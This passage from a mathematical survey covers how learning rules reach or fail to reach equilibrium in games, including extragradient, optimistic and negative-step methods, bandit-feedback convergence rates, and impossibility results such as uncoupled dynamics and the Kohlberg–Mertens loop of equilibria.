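$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2=\|w_t-w^*\|^2-2s\,(\xi(w_t)-\xi(w^*))\cdot(w_t-w^*)+s^2\|\xi(w_t)-\xi(w^*)\|^2$$

Strong monotonicity bounds the middle term and the Lipschitz constant bounds the last, so

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2\le(1-2sm+s^2L^2)\,\|w_t-w^*\|^2$$

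The distance falls at every step if $s<2m/L^2$. The best step size is $m/L^2$, which gives a factor of $1-m^2/L^2$. If the players' choices are limited to a convex set, they project each step back onto it. Projection never increases distances, so the same bound holds.

The squared distance is a Lyapunov function, but the players cannot compute it without already knowing $w^*$. A minimiser can evaluate its objective after each step and shorten the next step if the objective rose. Players in a game cannot check their distance from equilibrium this way, but they can sometimes measure exploitability instead. In a matrix game, according to *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026), the payoffs that the players observe for all their actions are enough to compute the exact exploitability of the current strategies. But exploitability can rise while the distance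 falls. On a slow inward spiral in Matching Pennies that starts at $p=0.8$, $q=0.5$, it climbs from 0.6 to nearly 0.85 within an eighth of a lap.

### Extragradient steps

When $m=0$ the bound above is useless, and on $xy$ gradient steps do diverge. Korpelevich's extragradient method of 1976 fixes this with a second gradient evaluation. The players compute a trial point $u$, then step from the original point using the slopes at $u$:

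$$u=w_t-s\,\xi(w_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-s\,\xi(u)$$

On $xy$ with $s=0.5$, players at (1, 1) first compute the trial point (0.5, 1.5). The slopes there are 1.5 for $x$ and 0.5 for $y$, so the real step from (1, 1) leads to (0.25, 1.25). The squared distance from the equilibrium falls from 2 to 1.625, a factor of 0.8125, which agrees with the formula $1-s^2+s^4$. A plain gradient step would have ended at the trial point, increasing the squared distance to 2.5, a factor of 1.25.

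The method works in every monotone game with Lipschitz gradients, and for unconstrained players the proof is short:

1. The new squared distance is $\|w_t-w^*\|^2-2s\,\xi(u)\cdot(w_t-w^*)+s^2\|\xi(u)\|^2$.
2. Monotonicity gives $\xi(u)\cdot(u-w^*)\ge0$, so $\xi(u)\cdot(w_t-w^*)$ is at least $\xi(u)\cdot(w_t-u)=s\,\xi(u)\cdot\xi(w_t)$.
3. The last two terms in step 1 therefore add up to at most $-s^2\|\xi(w_t)\|^2+s^2\|\xi(u)-\xi(w_t)\|^2$.
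4. Since $u$ lies at distance $s\|\xi(w_t)\|$ from $w_t$, the Lipschitz constant gives

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2\le\|w_t-w^*\|^2-s^2(1-s^2L^2)\,\|\xi(w_t)\|^2$$

This inequality serves the same purpose as the descent lemma. With $s=1/(\sqrt2L)$, each step reduces the squared distance to $w^*$ by at least $\|\xi(w_t)\|^2/(4L^2)$. Summing over $T$ steps shows that the smallest $\|\xi(w_t)\|^2$ among them is at most $4L^2\|w_0-w^*\|^2/T$.

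It also guarantees pointwise convergence, which descent on a single function does not. The distance to every equilibrium never grows, so play stays in a bounded region, and the gradients tend to zero. Play therefore keeps returning arbitrarily close to some point where $\xi=0$, which in a monotone game is an equilibrium. Since the distance to this equilibrium never grows either, play converges to it and cannot circle endlessly as it can on the Mexican hat.

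Shugart and Altschuler (2025) recount in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* that, for convex-concave problems, the $1/T$ rate for the squared gradient holds for the last iterate as well as the best one. Adding an anchor, which pulls the players slightly back towards their starting point after each update, improves the rate to $1/T^2$, the best possible order for methods that use only gradients.

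Multiplicative weights has an extragradient form too. In the version that Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, analyse, the trial step uses a very large learning rate, so that the trial strategy is close to a best response, and the real step uses a small rate $\eta$. Their progress measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equilibrium,

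$$D=\sum_i\sum_a x^*_{ia}\ln\frac{x^*_{ia}}{x_{ia}}$$

which equals the quantity $G$ of the cycling proofs plus a constant. Ordinary multiplicative weights raises $D$ at every step if all players use the same step size and the equilibrium is interior. Here, for payoffs between 0 and 1 and in the limit of exact best responses, each round lowers $D$ by at least $\eta$ times the current exploitability, minus $4\eta^2$. It must therefore fall as long as exploitability is above $4\eta$. For games with a unique equilibrium, Fasoulakis and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks geometrically if $\eta$ is small enough, at a rate that depends on the game. They also prove that the rule is not no-regret, so a player who uses it gives up the protection against arbitrary opponents.

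### Optimistic updates

In repeated play, an extragradient step costs an extra round, because the players need to know the slopes at the trial point. Optimistic updates use the previous slopes as a forecast instead. Without constraints the rule is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-s\,\big(2\xi(w_t)-\xi(w_{t-1})\big)$$

On $xy$ with $s=0.3$, play starts at (1, 1), and the first step is a plain one because there are no earlier slopes. The squared distance to the equilibrium goes from 2 to 2.18, then 2.06, then 1.86, and in the long run each step multiplies it by 0.9. The first step moves away from the equilibrium, so the distance itself is not a Lyapunov function for this rule.

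A nearby quantity is. Write the rule with a base point $b_t$. The players choose $w_t=b_t-s\,\xi(w_{t-1})$, then move the base to $b_{t+1}=b_t-s\,\xi(w_t)$. Repeating the extragradient proof shows that for $s\le0.4/L$ the quantity

$$\|b_t-w^*\|^2+\tfrac{s^2}{2}\,\|\xi(w_{t-1})-\xi(w_{t-2})\|^2$$

falls in every round by at least $\tfrac{s^2}{2}\|\xi(w_{t-1})\|^2$. The second term keeps account of how wrong the last forecast was.

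Constraints make the proof much harder. Farina reports that Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng found a suitable Lyapunov function by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that a computer can solve. They used it to prove that, under optimistic gradient steps in zero-sum games, the exploitability of the current strategies falls like $1/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/T$ for the average strategies.

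### Regularising the game

We can also change the game so that plain gradient steps converge. If we add $\tfrac{\tau}{2}x^2$ to the loss of $x$ and $\tfrac{\tau}{2}y^2$ to the loss of $y$, the game on $xy$ becomes strongly monotone with $m=\tau$. This is the game with curvature $c=\tau$ from the discussion of progress without a potential, where gradient steps converge more slowly as the curvature shrinks.

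Convergence is therefore slow with a weak regulariser, while a strong one moves the equilibrium. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) note in *The Harder Path* that the exploitability of the regularised equilibrium in the original game is at most proportional to $\tau$. A learner can avoid this trade-off by gradually removing the regulariser, or by keeping its strength fixed and moving its centre.

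Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced, pulls each player towards a reference strategy $\rho$ called the magnet. If $v_a$ is the payoff of action $a$, the update is

$$x_a(t+1)\;\propto\;\left[x_a(t)\,\rho_a^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta v_a(t)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is multiplicative weights. In Matching Pennies with a uniform magnet, each round near the equilibrium multiplies the squared distance to it, in log-odds, by $(1+\eta^2)/(1+\alpha\eta)^2$. For $\eta=0.1$ this factor is 1.01 without the magnet and 0.971 with $\alpha=0.2$, so a weak magnet makes the strategies spiral towards the equilibrium instead of away from it.

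In that game the magnet is already at the equilibrium, so the bias is not visible. If player 1 instead wins 3 on heads–heads, with player 2 losing 3, and the other payoffs stay the same, both players show heads with probability 1/3 at equilibrium. With $\alpha=0.2$ and a uniform magnet, the update settles at $p=0.359$, $q=0.314$, where exploitability is 0.09. Moving the magnet to this point and running the update again reduces exploitability to 0.018.

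The biased resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not exclusively. Sokota and colleagues prove that their method approaches it with an error that shrinks by a constant factor per step, even in sequential games with hidden information. It is less clear whether the method still converges when the magnet moves or its pull fades. *NashDreamer* (2026), on model-based learning in such games, reports no known convergence proof for either case.

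An earlier paper, *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), adds the pull to the rewards instead of the update. It extends the recurrence theorem for follow-the-regularised-leader to sequential games with hidden information, under a monotonicity condition. It also proves that several changes to the rewards make play converge to a slightly shifted equilibrium, and shows how to recover the original equilibrium when it is interior.

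The version in evolutionary game theory adds a mutation term $M(c_a-x_a)$ to the replicator dynamic, which draws each probability towards a fixed value $c_a$. In Matching Pennies with $c_a=1/2$, the squared distance to the equilibrium then shrinks at the rate $2M$ near the equilibrium instead of staying constant. Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mutation-bias learning* that a simple learning rule based only on sampled payoffs follows this dynamic closely and converges to an approximate equilibrium in monotone games. In their experiments, the rule still converged in games of higher dimension, where two more complicated algorithms deteriorated.

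### Negative step sizes

For almost fifty years researchers modified gradient descent-ascent because no ordinary choice of step sizes made it converge on $xy$. It fails because a step of size $\alpha$ for $x$ and $\beta$ for $y$ multiplies every area in the plane by $1+\alpha\beta$. If neither step size is negative, areas never shrink, so a disc of starting points cannot contract to the equilibrium.

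Shugart and Altschuler (2025) let the step sizes be negative. On $xy$, the first step uses $h$ for $x$ and $-h$ for $y$, and the second swaps them:

$$(x,\,y)\;\to\;(x-hy,\;y-hx)\;\to\;\big((1-h^2)x,\;(1-h^2)y\big)$$

From (1, −1) with $h=0.5$, play moves out to (1.5, −1.5) and then back to (0.75, −0.75). A single step can increase the distance to the equilibrium, but each pair of steps cuts it by a quarter. A pair multiplies the squared distance by 0.5625, while one extragradient step of the same size, which also uses two gradient evaluations, multiplies it by 0.8125.

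Each pair of steps reduces $H=\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$, the quantity that continuous play conserves in Hamiltonian games. When the payoff is bilinear, the pair is exactly one gradient-descent step of size $h^2$ on $H$. Shugart and Altschuler compare this to parallel parking, in which the forward and backward movements cancel to first order, leaving a small sideways movement that the car could not make directly. Since minimising $H$ is ordinary optimisation, they can use the best step-size schedules for quadratic functions. With these schedules, the number of steps grows like $\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero curvature of $H$, whereas the known bounds for extragradient and optimistic steps grow like $\kappa$.

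General convex-concave payoffs require a different schedule. One player, chosen at random, steps forward while the other steps back, and then the player who stepped back steps forward alone. On average, a pair of steps combines half an ordinary step with a small step down $H$. The guarantee is for the best iterate rather than the last, and its squared gradient shrinks at the same $1/T$ rate as with extragradient.

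### When one player's problem is not convex

In some training problems, a minimiser adjusts a model's parameters $x$ while a maximiser chooses weights $y$ on the training examples, giving more weight to those the model handles badly. The payoff $f(x,y)$ is concave in $y$ but not convex in $x$, so the game is not monotone and the distance arguments do not apply.

A sensible target for the minimiser is the worst case, $\phi(x)=\max_y f(x,y)$. But $\phi$ can have kinks, and evaluating it means solving the maximiser's problem. Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, avoid this with a moving centre $z$ and the regularised payoff

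$$G_z(x,y)=f(x,y)+L\|x-z\|^2-\tfrac r2\|y\|^2$$

If $f$ is $L$-smooth, its curvature in $x$ is at least $-L$. The new term adds $2L$, so $G_z$ is strongly convex in $x$. With a small $r$, $G_z$ is also strongly concave in $y$, which makes the game strongly monotone for any fixed $z$. Let $p(z)$ be the game's equilibrium value, a smoothed version of $\phi$.

Each iteration takes one extragradient step on $G_z$, with momentum for $y$, and then moves $z$ a small fraction $\beta$ of the way towards $x$. The centre's move is a gradient-descent step on $p$ with an error, because $x$ has not quite reached the equilibrium for the current $z$. Moving the centre also shifts the equilibrium that the players are chasing. The proof therefore follows the sum

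$$V=p(z)-\inf p+E$$

where $E\ge0$ is an energy that measures how far the players lag behind that equilibrium. With the centre fixed, $E$ shrinks by a constant factor per step. When the centre moves, the fall in $p$ is large enough to pay for the extra lag. The result is that $V$ falls at every iteration by at least $\tfrac{\beta}{4L}\|\nabla p(z)\|^2$, plus multiples of the squared lag of $x$ and of other errors.

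The rest of the argument is a telescoping sum. Since $V$ cannot go below zero, the gradients must become small at some iteration. The method cannot compute $V$ during the run, but it can compute a residual that bounds both players' gradients, and it returns the iterate with the smallest residual.

The method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ gradient evaluations to make both players' slopes smaller than $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ to make the slope of a smoothed $\phi$ that small. Minimising one smooth function takes $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Ten times the accuracy therefore multiplies the work by about 316 or 1,000, compared with 100 for minimisation. Zhang and colleagues prove lower bounds of the same orders for methods that, apart from projections, move only in directions revealed by earlier gradients. The method guarantees only a nearly stationary point at some step of the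 run. This is weaker than convergence of the strategies, and the point need not be close to a Nash equilibrium.

### What the players see

Apart from mutation-bias learning, the methods so far assume exact gradients. In a finite game, this means each player knows the average payoff of every action against the opponent's current mixed strategy. The table shows how quickly exploitability can fall in two-player zero-sum games with payoffs in a fixed range, ignoring logarithmic factors and dependence on the number of actions.

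| What each player sees after round $t$ | Average strategies | Current strategies |
|---|---|---|
| what every action would have earned on average | $1/t$ | $1/t$ |
| its own payoff and the opponent's action | $t^{-1/2}$ | $t^{-1/2}$ |
| only its own payoff | $t^{-1/2}$ | $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation, $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability |

Hait and colleagues report that several methods achieve a $1/t$ rate for current strategies. The $1/\sqrt t$ rate that Fasoulakis and colleagues give as the best known is the rate for plain extragradient and optimistic gradient steps. For a fixed game, optimistic multiplicative weights can eventually converge faster than any power of $1/t$, with constants that depend on the game.

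Only the bottom row has a gap between the two columns. *The Harder Path* explains it with a game in which the entries are the row player's probabilities of losing a round:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | $2/3-\varepsilon$ | $1/3+\varepsilon$ |
| **Row 2** | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The column player's equilibrium strategy is an even mixture for every $\varepsilon$, but the row player's puts probability 0.59 on row 1 if $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 0.43 if $\varepsilon=-0.05$. If the column player chooses column 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$, row 1 loses with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac\delta3-2\delta\varepsilon$ and row 2 with probability $\tfrac12-\tfrac\delta3$. At $\delta=0$ both probabilities are one half, so the row player learns nothing about $\varepsilon$, and the closer $\delta$ is to 0, the less it can learn.

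Each round gives information about $\varepsilon$ proportional to $(\delta\varepsilon)^2$, and the row player needs a fixed total to tell the two cases apart. If exploitability must fall like $t^{-a}$, then $\delta$ can be at most of order $t^{-a}$, and by round $T$ the players must be able to tell the cases apart when $\varepsilon$ is of order $T^{-a}$. The total information is then of order $T^{1-2a}\cdot T^{-2a}=T^{1-4a}$, which is enough only if $a\le1/4$.

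If only the expected exploitability matters, the players can do better by concentrating their exploration in occasional rounds. If the column player tilts strongly in round $t$ with probability $t^{-a}$ and otherwise not at all, the total becomes $T^{1-3a}$ and the limit on $a$ is $1/3$. Fiegel and colleagues cover both cases with the $L^p$ size of the exploitability, which is the $p$-th root of the expected value of its $p$-th power. (Here $p$ is an exponent, not a probability of heads.) A larger $p$ gives more weight to rare bad rounds. For $p$ between 0 and 2, no pair of learners who see only their own payoffs can guarantee a rate better than order $t^{-1/(2+p)}$.

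The same calculation gives an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. In round $t$, the players explore with probability $t^{-p/(2+p)}$ and otherwise play their current best estimate. However, they must explore in the same rounds, so they need a shared random number. The estimate is also an average of past strategies. Fiegel and colleagues also give a regularised method that needs no averaging and reaches a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ at round $T$, but the players must fix $T$ in advance.

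Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, removed both requirements. With high probability, exploitability stays below a bound of order $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms, in every round. Each player sees only the payoff of the action they took and estimates the full payoff vector by dividing that payoff by the action's probability, so the estimates become very noisy when the probability is tiny. The log-barrier regulariser, $-\sum_a\ln x_a$, makes small probabilities change slowly enough to control this noise. Its strength shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$.

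Their proof does not track the distance to the regularised equilibrium, which moves as the regulariser fades. It tracks the squared length $U_t$ of the regularised gradient field, suitably adjusted for the constraints. In a simplified version without constraints, its expected value obeys

$$U_{t+1}\le\left(1-\tfrac1t\right)U_t+C\,t^{-3/2}$$

for some constant $C$. The first term is a step-wise fall and the second is noise. Together they make $U_t$ shrink like $t^{-1/2}$, so the gradient itself shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$. Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, obtain the same rate when the players choose from arbitrary bounded convex sets and observe the exact payoff of the strategies they chose.

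Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average strategies need about 10,000 rounds to reach an exploitability of 0.01. The current strategies need a million rounds to reach it in expectation and 100 million to reach it with high probability.

Seeing the opponent's action removes this penalty. In the example, the row player can then estimate the two entries of row 1 separately, even when the column player mixes evenly. Players still cannot simply stop using actions that look bad. Hait and colleagues give an example in which a nearly optimal pair of actions has exploitability $2\varepsilon$, but the players can learn $\varepsilon$ only from pairs whose exploitability is above 1. Their algorithm uses a log-barrier to keep every action in use, and its exploitability is of order $d^2/\sqrt t$ for $d$ actions per player.

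*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves this to $\sqrt{d/t}$, again up to logarithms. No method can beat that order, because when all columns of the game are identical, the row player faces the ordinary one-player problem of finding the best of $d$ actions. With ten actions, the improvement reduces the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about a thousand. The algorithm works in phases. If exploitability is at most $e$ when a phase starts, then with high probability it is at most $e/2$ when the phase ends and never exceeds $5e/4$ in between. Exploitability is therefore guaranteed to fall over each phase, but not in every round.

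### Where the methods fail

Each method converges only if its step size $s$ is below some limit. On $xy$, extragradient stays at a constant distance from the equilibrium at $s=1$, and at $s=1.2$ each step multiplies the squared distance by 1.63. The optimistic method diverges on the same game when $s$ is above about 0.58. These limits scale with $1/L$, so players who underestimate $L$ may choose too large a step and diverge in a game where a smaller step would converge.

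Extragradient and optimistic steps also need monotonicity, or something close to it, to converge. When Hsieh and colleagues added the small term $\varepsilon(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4)$ to $xy$, both methods went into a cycle.

Some failures come from the choice of regulariser. Farina describes a zero-sum game in which player 1's payoffs are 0.51 and 0.5 for the first action and 0 and 1 for the second. Optimistic multiplicative weights pushes the probability of player 1's first action to within $e^{-50}$ of 1. The second action can gain on the first by at most 0.5 per round, so with a learning rate of 0.1 it takes at least 900 rounds to bring its probability back up to 1%. More extreme versions of the game lengthen the wait, and no convergence rate that depends only on the number of actions can hold for optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader under standard regularisers. Optimistic gradient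 ascent avoids the problem because projection discards the distance by which a step overshoots the boundary.

In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel and colleagues tried to shrink an entropy regulariser over time but could not prove convergence, because the regularised equilibria sometimes approach the true equilibrium too slowly when it lies on the boundary of the strategy space. A regulariser with fixed strength and centre leaves a permanent error unless its centre is an equilibrium.

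Negative step sizes depend on distinguishing the minimiser from the maximiser, so they do not carry over to general monotone games. The simple schedule for bilinear payoffs also fails on some convex-concave ones. Negative step sizes require each player to step against its own interest at scheduled times, which suits one program solving a min-max problem better than two independent learners. The descent potential of Zhang, Xu and So needs concavity in $y$. Without it, the exponential lower bound on queries for min-max problems applies, so no method can guarantee even an approximate local solution in reasonable time.

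## What no learning rule can guarantee

The methods that recover convergence all require a special kind of game. Economists and computer scientists spent decades looking for a learning rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, and several theorems explain why they had so little success. The theorems make different assumptions about the rule, the game and the meaning of convergence, and dropping one of these assumptions often makes convergence possible.

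### Players who know only their own payoffs

A player can usually see what its opponents do, but not why they do it. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's movement depends only on everybody's current strategies and on that player's own payoff function:

$$\dot x_i = F_i(x;\,u_i)$$

Gradient play and the replicator dynamic are uncoupled, but the rule "move straight towards the equilibrium" is not, because the equilibrium's position depends on every player's payoffs.

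Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. They do not assume that players try to raise their payoffs. Their convergence requirement is slightly stronger than usual because small deviations from the equilibrium must also die out exponentially, which means that every eigenvalue of the rule's Jacobian (the table of slopes of $F$) has a negative real part at the equilibrium.

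Their main example has three players in a circle, each with two actions, and each wants to differ from the next player. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ if it plays the first action and the next player plays the second, 1 if it plays the second and the next player plays the first, and 0 if their actions agree. The three players cannot all differ from their neighbours, so the game has no pure equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, every player mixes, and player $i$ is indifferent only if the next player chooses the first action with probability $a_i/(1+a_i)$. Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on $a_3$, which player 1 does not know.

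1. If every $a_i$ is 1, the equilibrium is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Raising $a_3$ to 1.5 moves it to (0.6, 0.5, 0.5).
2. Player 1 has the same payoffs in both games, so an uncoupled rule moves it in the same way in both. It must stand still at (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) in the new game, so it also stands still there in the original one. The same goes for every value of $x_1$ close to 0.5.
3. In the original game, player 1 therefore does not react to its own displacement, so $\partial F_1/\partial x_1=0$ at the equilibrium. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3.
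4. The diagonal of the Jacobian is zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. They cannot all have negative real parts.

A similar argument shows that player 1 does not react to player 3 either, so each row of the Jacobian has only one entry that can be nonzero. The eigenvalues are the three cube roots of the product of these entries. Unless the product is zero, the roots are evenly spaced around zero, so at least one has a positive real part. Under the replicator dynamic, all three entries are −1/2 and the eigenvalues are −1/2 and $1/4\pm0.43i$, so small deviations spiral outwards and grow like $e^{t/4}$.

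The problem also arises without mixed strategies. In Hart and Mas-Colell's other example, two players each choose a point in a disc, and near the centre each player's best response is twice the other's position. The centre is the only equilibrium, and it is strict, meaning that either player would lose by moving alone. But an uncoupled player has to approach its best response to the other's current position, because the other might have no reason to move. So each player moves towards twice the other's position, and they drive each other away from the centre.

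The theorem does not apply to some special families of games, because knowing that a game belongs to the family tells a player something about the opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's, so an uncoupled rule has the same payoff information as a coupled one. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in every finite game. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a conservation law under which there must be some coordination in either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

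### Memory and random search

The theorem also assumes that players react only to the current state and never randomise. Hart and Mas-Colell later dropped both assumptions in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*. If players recall the last two rounds, some uncoupled rules make play converge with probability 1 to a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one.

The following rule eventually leads players to a pure equilibrium in any game that has one. Each player repeats their last action if the last two rounds were identical and that action was a best response. Otherwise, they draw an action at random. Once play has been at the same pure equilibrium for two rounds, no player changes action again. From any other history, there is a positive chance that the random draws bring play to this state within three rounds. This chance recurs until play reaches that state, so it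 eventually does.

One round of recall is not enough, as this game shows (player 1 chooses the row, and its payoff comes first):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is at row 3, column 3. In every other cell, exactly one player is best-responding. That player must repeat its action, because it cannot rule out that the cell is the game's only pure equilibrium, which the rule must not leave. Only the other player can move. To reach the equilibrium from another cell in column 3, player 1 would have to change rows, but it earns 1 in every row there and so stays. From another cell in row 3, player 2 would have to change columns, and it stays for the same reason. Play that starts outside the equilibrium therefore never reaches it. According to *Self-stabilizing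 uncoupled dynamics* (2014), one round of recall is enough in two-player games without ties of this kind, but not in all such games with three players.

Mixed equilibria are harder to reach. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, recount that random experimentation with finite memory can bring play close to equilibrium in every finite game. They show that no finite memory suffices for one infinite family of games in which players exchange quantum states instead of observing each other's actions, even though one player has a dominant strategy in each game. The other player's best response is a transformation that no physical device can perform exactly on an unknown state.

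Deterministic players can also keep extra internal variables, such as a forecast of their future payoffs. Toonsi and Shamma prove in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) that for any isolated equilibrium in which everybody uses all their actions, some rule with such variables converges to it from nearby. But for every such rule, there is also a game with a single equilibrium of this kind that the rule does not reach. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives two four-player games with the same payoff matrices and the same mixed equilibrium. A version of the replicator dynamic with a forecast can reach that equilibrium in one game but not in the other.

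Random search is also slow. Each player's payoffs are private, and the other players learn about them only from that player's actions. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, for some fixed error, every uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of players to reach an approximate equilibrium in some games with two actions per player.

### Games with nowhere good to stop

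Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, puts no limit on what the players know. The next state may be any function of all the earlier ones. The players have continuous variables and smooth losses that need not be convex, and Letcher asks for two things:

- The rule stops only at critical points, where every player's own slope is zero.
- From almost every start, and with suitable step sizes, the rule avoids strict maxima. These are critical points where $v\cdot Jv<0$ for every nonzero $v$, with $J$ the Jacobian of the joint gradient field. At such a point, every player could lower its loss by moving in any direction.

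Gradient descent on a single function satisfies both, and converges if the function is analytic and rises without limit in every direction. With two losses, Letcher shows that no rule can be relied on to do all of this. A zero-sum example is the easiest to follow. Let $x$ minimise and $y$ maximise

$$f(x,y)=xy-\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2+\tfrac14x^4-\tfrac14y^4$$

The only critical point is (0, 0), and it is a strict maximum. Under continuous gradient play, the terms from $xy$ cancel, and half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate $x^2+y^2-x^4-y^4$. This rate is positive inside the circle of radius 1, except at the origin, and negative outside the circle of radius $\sqrt2$. Play that starts anywhere but the origin therefore ends up in the ring between the two circles, which contains no critical point, and keeps circling there forever. Letcher proves that, for small enough step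 sizes and almost every start, extragradient, optimistic gradient steps and a range of other methods also stay bounded without converging.

Letcher's main theorem uses a different two-player game, in which both losses rise without limit in every direction and the only critical point is again a strict maximum. In this game, every rule either sends both players to infinite loss, converges to the maximum, stops at a point that is not critical, or stays bounded without converging. A single loss that rises this way has a lowest point, which is critical, but two losses can have low points in different places, where the players' slopes are not both zero.

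These games also exclude Lyapunov functions. Suppose a continuous rule keeps play bounded and some continuous function falls at every step until the rule stops. The rule must then stop at any state that play keeps approaching. The only such state is the critical point, which is the strict maximum, so play would converge to it.

Neither game has a pure Nash equilibrium, because a player at (0, 0) gains by moving. Letcher acknowledges that the result has more to do with games that lack a satisfactory outcome than with the algorithms. But play can also fail to converge when a good outcome exists. For any reasonable rule and any fixed distribution of starting points, Letcher constructs a game whose only critical point is a strict minimum that attracts such a small region that play fails to converge with probability as close to 1 as desired. Because the game is chosen to suit the starting distribution,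 the theorem does not establish how often this happens in practice. Letcher leaves open whether it happens when training large networks.

### A loop of equilibria

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, so in finite games a rule always has somewhere to go. Milionis and colleagues nevertheless found an obstacle in a game that Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
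|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Top is always a best response for player 1. Middle is a best response only if player 2 never plays Left, and Bottom only if player 2 never plays Right. The game is symmetric, so the same conditions hold for player 2's Left, Centre and Right. The six pure equilibria are therefore all the cells except Top–Centre, Middle–Left and Bottom–Right.

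Mixed equilibria connect the six cells. At Top–Left, player 2 can shift any amount of probability to Right without lowering their payoff, which leads to Top–Right. There player 1 can shift from Top to Middle, and the path continues through Middle–Right, Middle–Centre, Bottom–Centre and Bottom–Left back to Top–Left. The equilibria form a closed loop in a four-dimensional space of strategies.

Milionis and colleagues proved that no continuous rule that is deterministic and memoryless can have exactly this loop as its chain recurrent set, the set of states to which play can return with the help of arbitrarily small errors. They use the Conley index, which compares the holes in an attractor with the holes in the region that it attracts. In continuous time, the idea fits into four steps:

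1. Suppose that the loop is the whole chain recurrent set. Then it attracts every state, and after some time $T$ all of play lies inside a thin tube around it.
2. The space of strategies has no holes, so we can stretch a disc across the loop, with the loop as its rim.
3. Let every point of the disc follow the rule for time $T$. The disc may bend, but it does not tear, and it ends up inside the tube. States on the loop can only move along the loop, so the rim still goes round the tube once.
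4. No disc inside a tube can have such a rim, because filling it in would mean crossing the hole in the middle.

The obstacle comes from requiring the chain recurrent states to be the whole loop and nothing else. Players can move straight to one chosen equilibrium on the loop, say Top–Left, from every start. Suppose they also slow down and stop at every other equilibrium they meet. A small error can then push them off the loop at Middle–Centre, and they move straight across to Top–Left. Further small errors can carry them along the loop back to Middle–Centre. All the states on the way across are therefore chain recurrent, although they are not equilibria.

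The game is also degenerate, which for a two-player game means that some strategy using $k$ actions has more than $k$ pure best responses. Here all three rows earn 0 against Centre, so that one action has three best responses. Almost every small change to the 18 payoffs removes the degeneracy and leaves a finite number of separate equilibria. For non-degenerate games, Milionis and colleagues give a rule whose chain recurrent set is exactly the set of Nash equilibria. Under this rule, the players move straight towards one fixed equilibrium at a speed proportional to exploitability.

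The obstacle returns for approximate equilibria. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, the strategies from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ form a thickened loop. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, computer calculations show that the hole stays open up to at least $\varepsilon=0.09$ and closes before 0.12. If we change every payoff by much less than $\varepsilon$, the approximate equilibria of the new game still contain the old loop and lie inside the thick ring. The disc argument works as before, so the theorem covers a set of games with positive measure. But it excludes only rules whose chain recurrent states are exactly the approximate equilibria. Most of these games are non-degenerate, so the players can still reach an exact equilibrium.

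Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, found a similar loop in a zero-sum game with a quadratic payoff. The players choose points $x$ and $y$ in the unit cube. Player 1 maximises, and player 2 minimises,

$$\phi(x)+\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2,\qquad \phi(z)=z_1z_2-z_1z_3+z_2z_3-z_2$$

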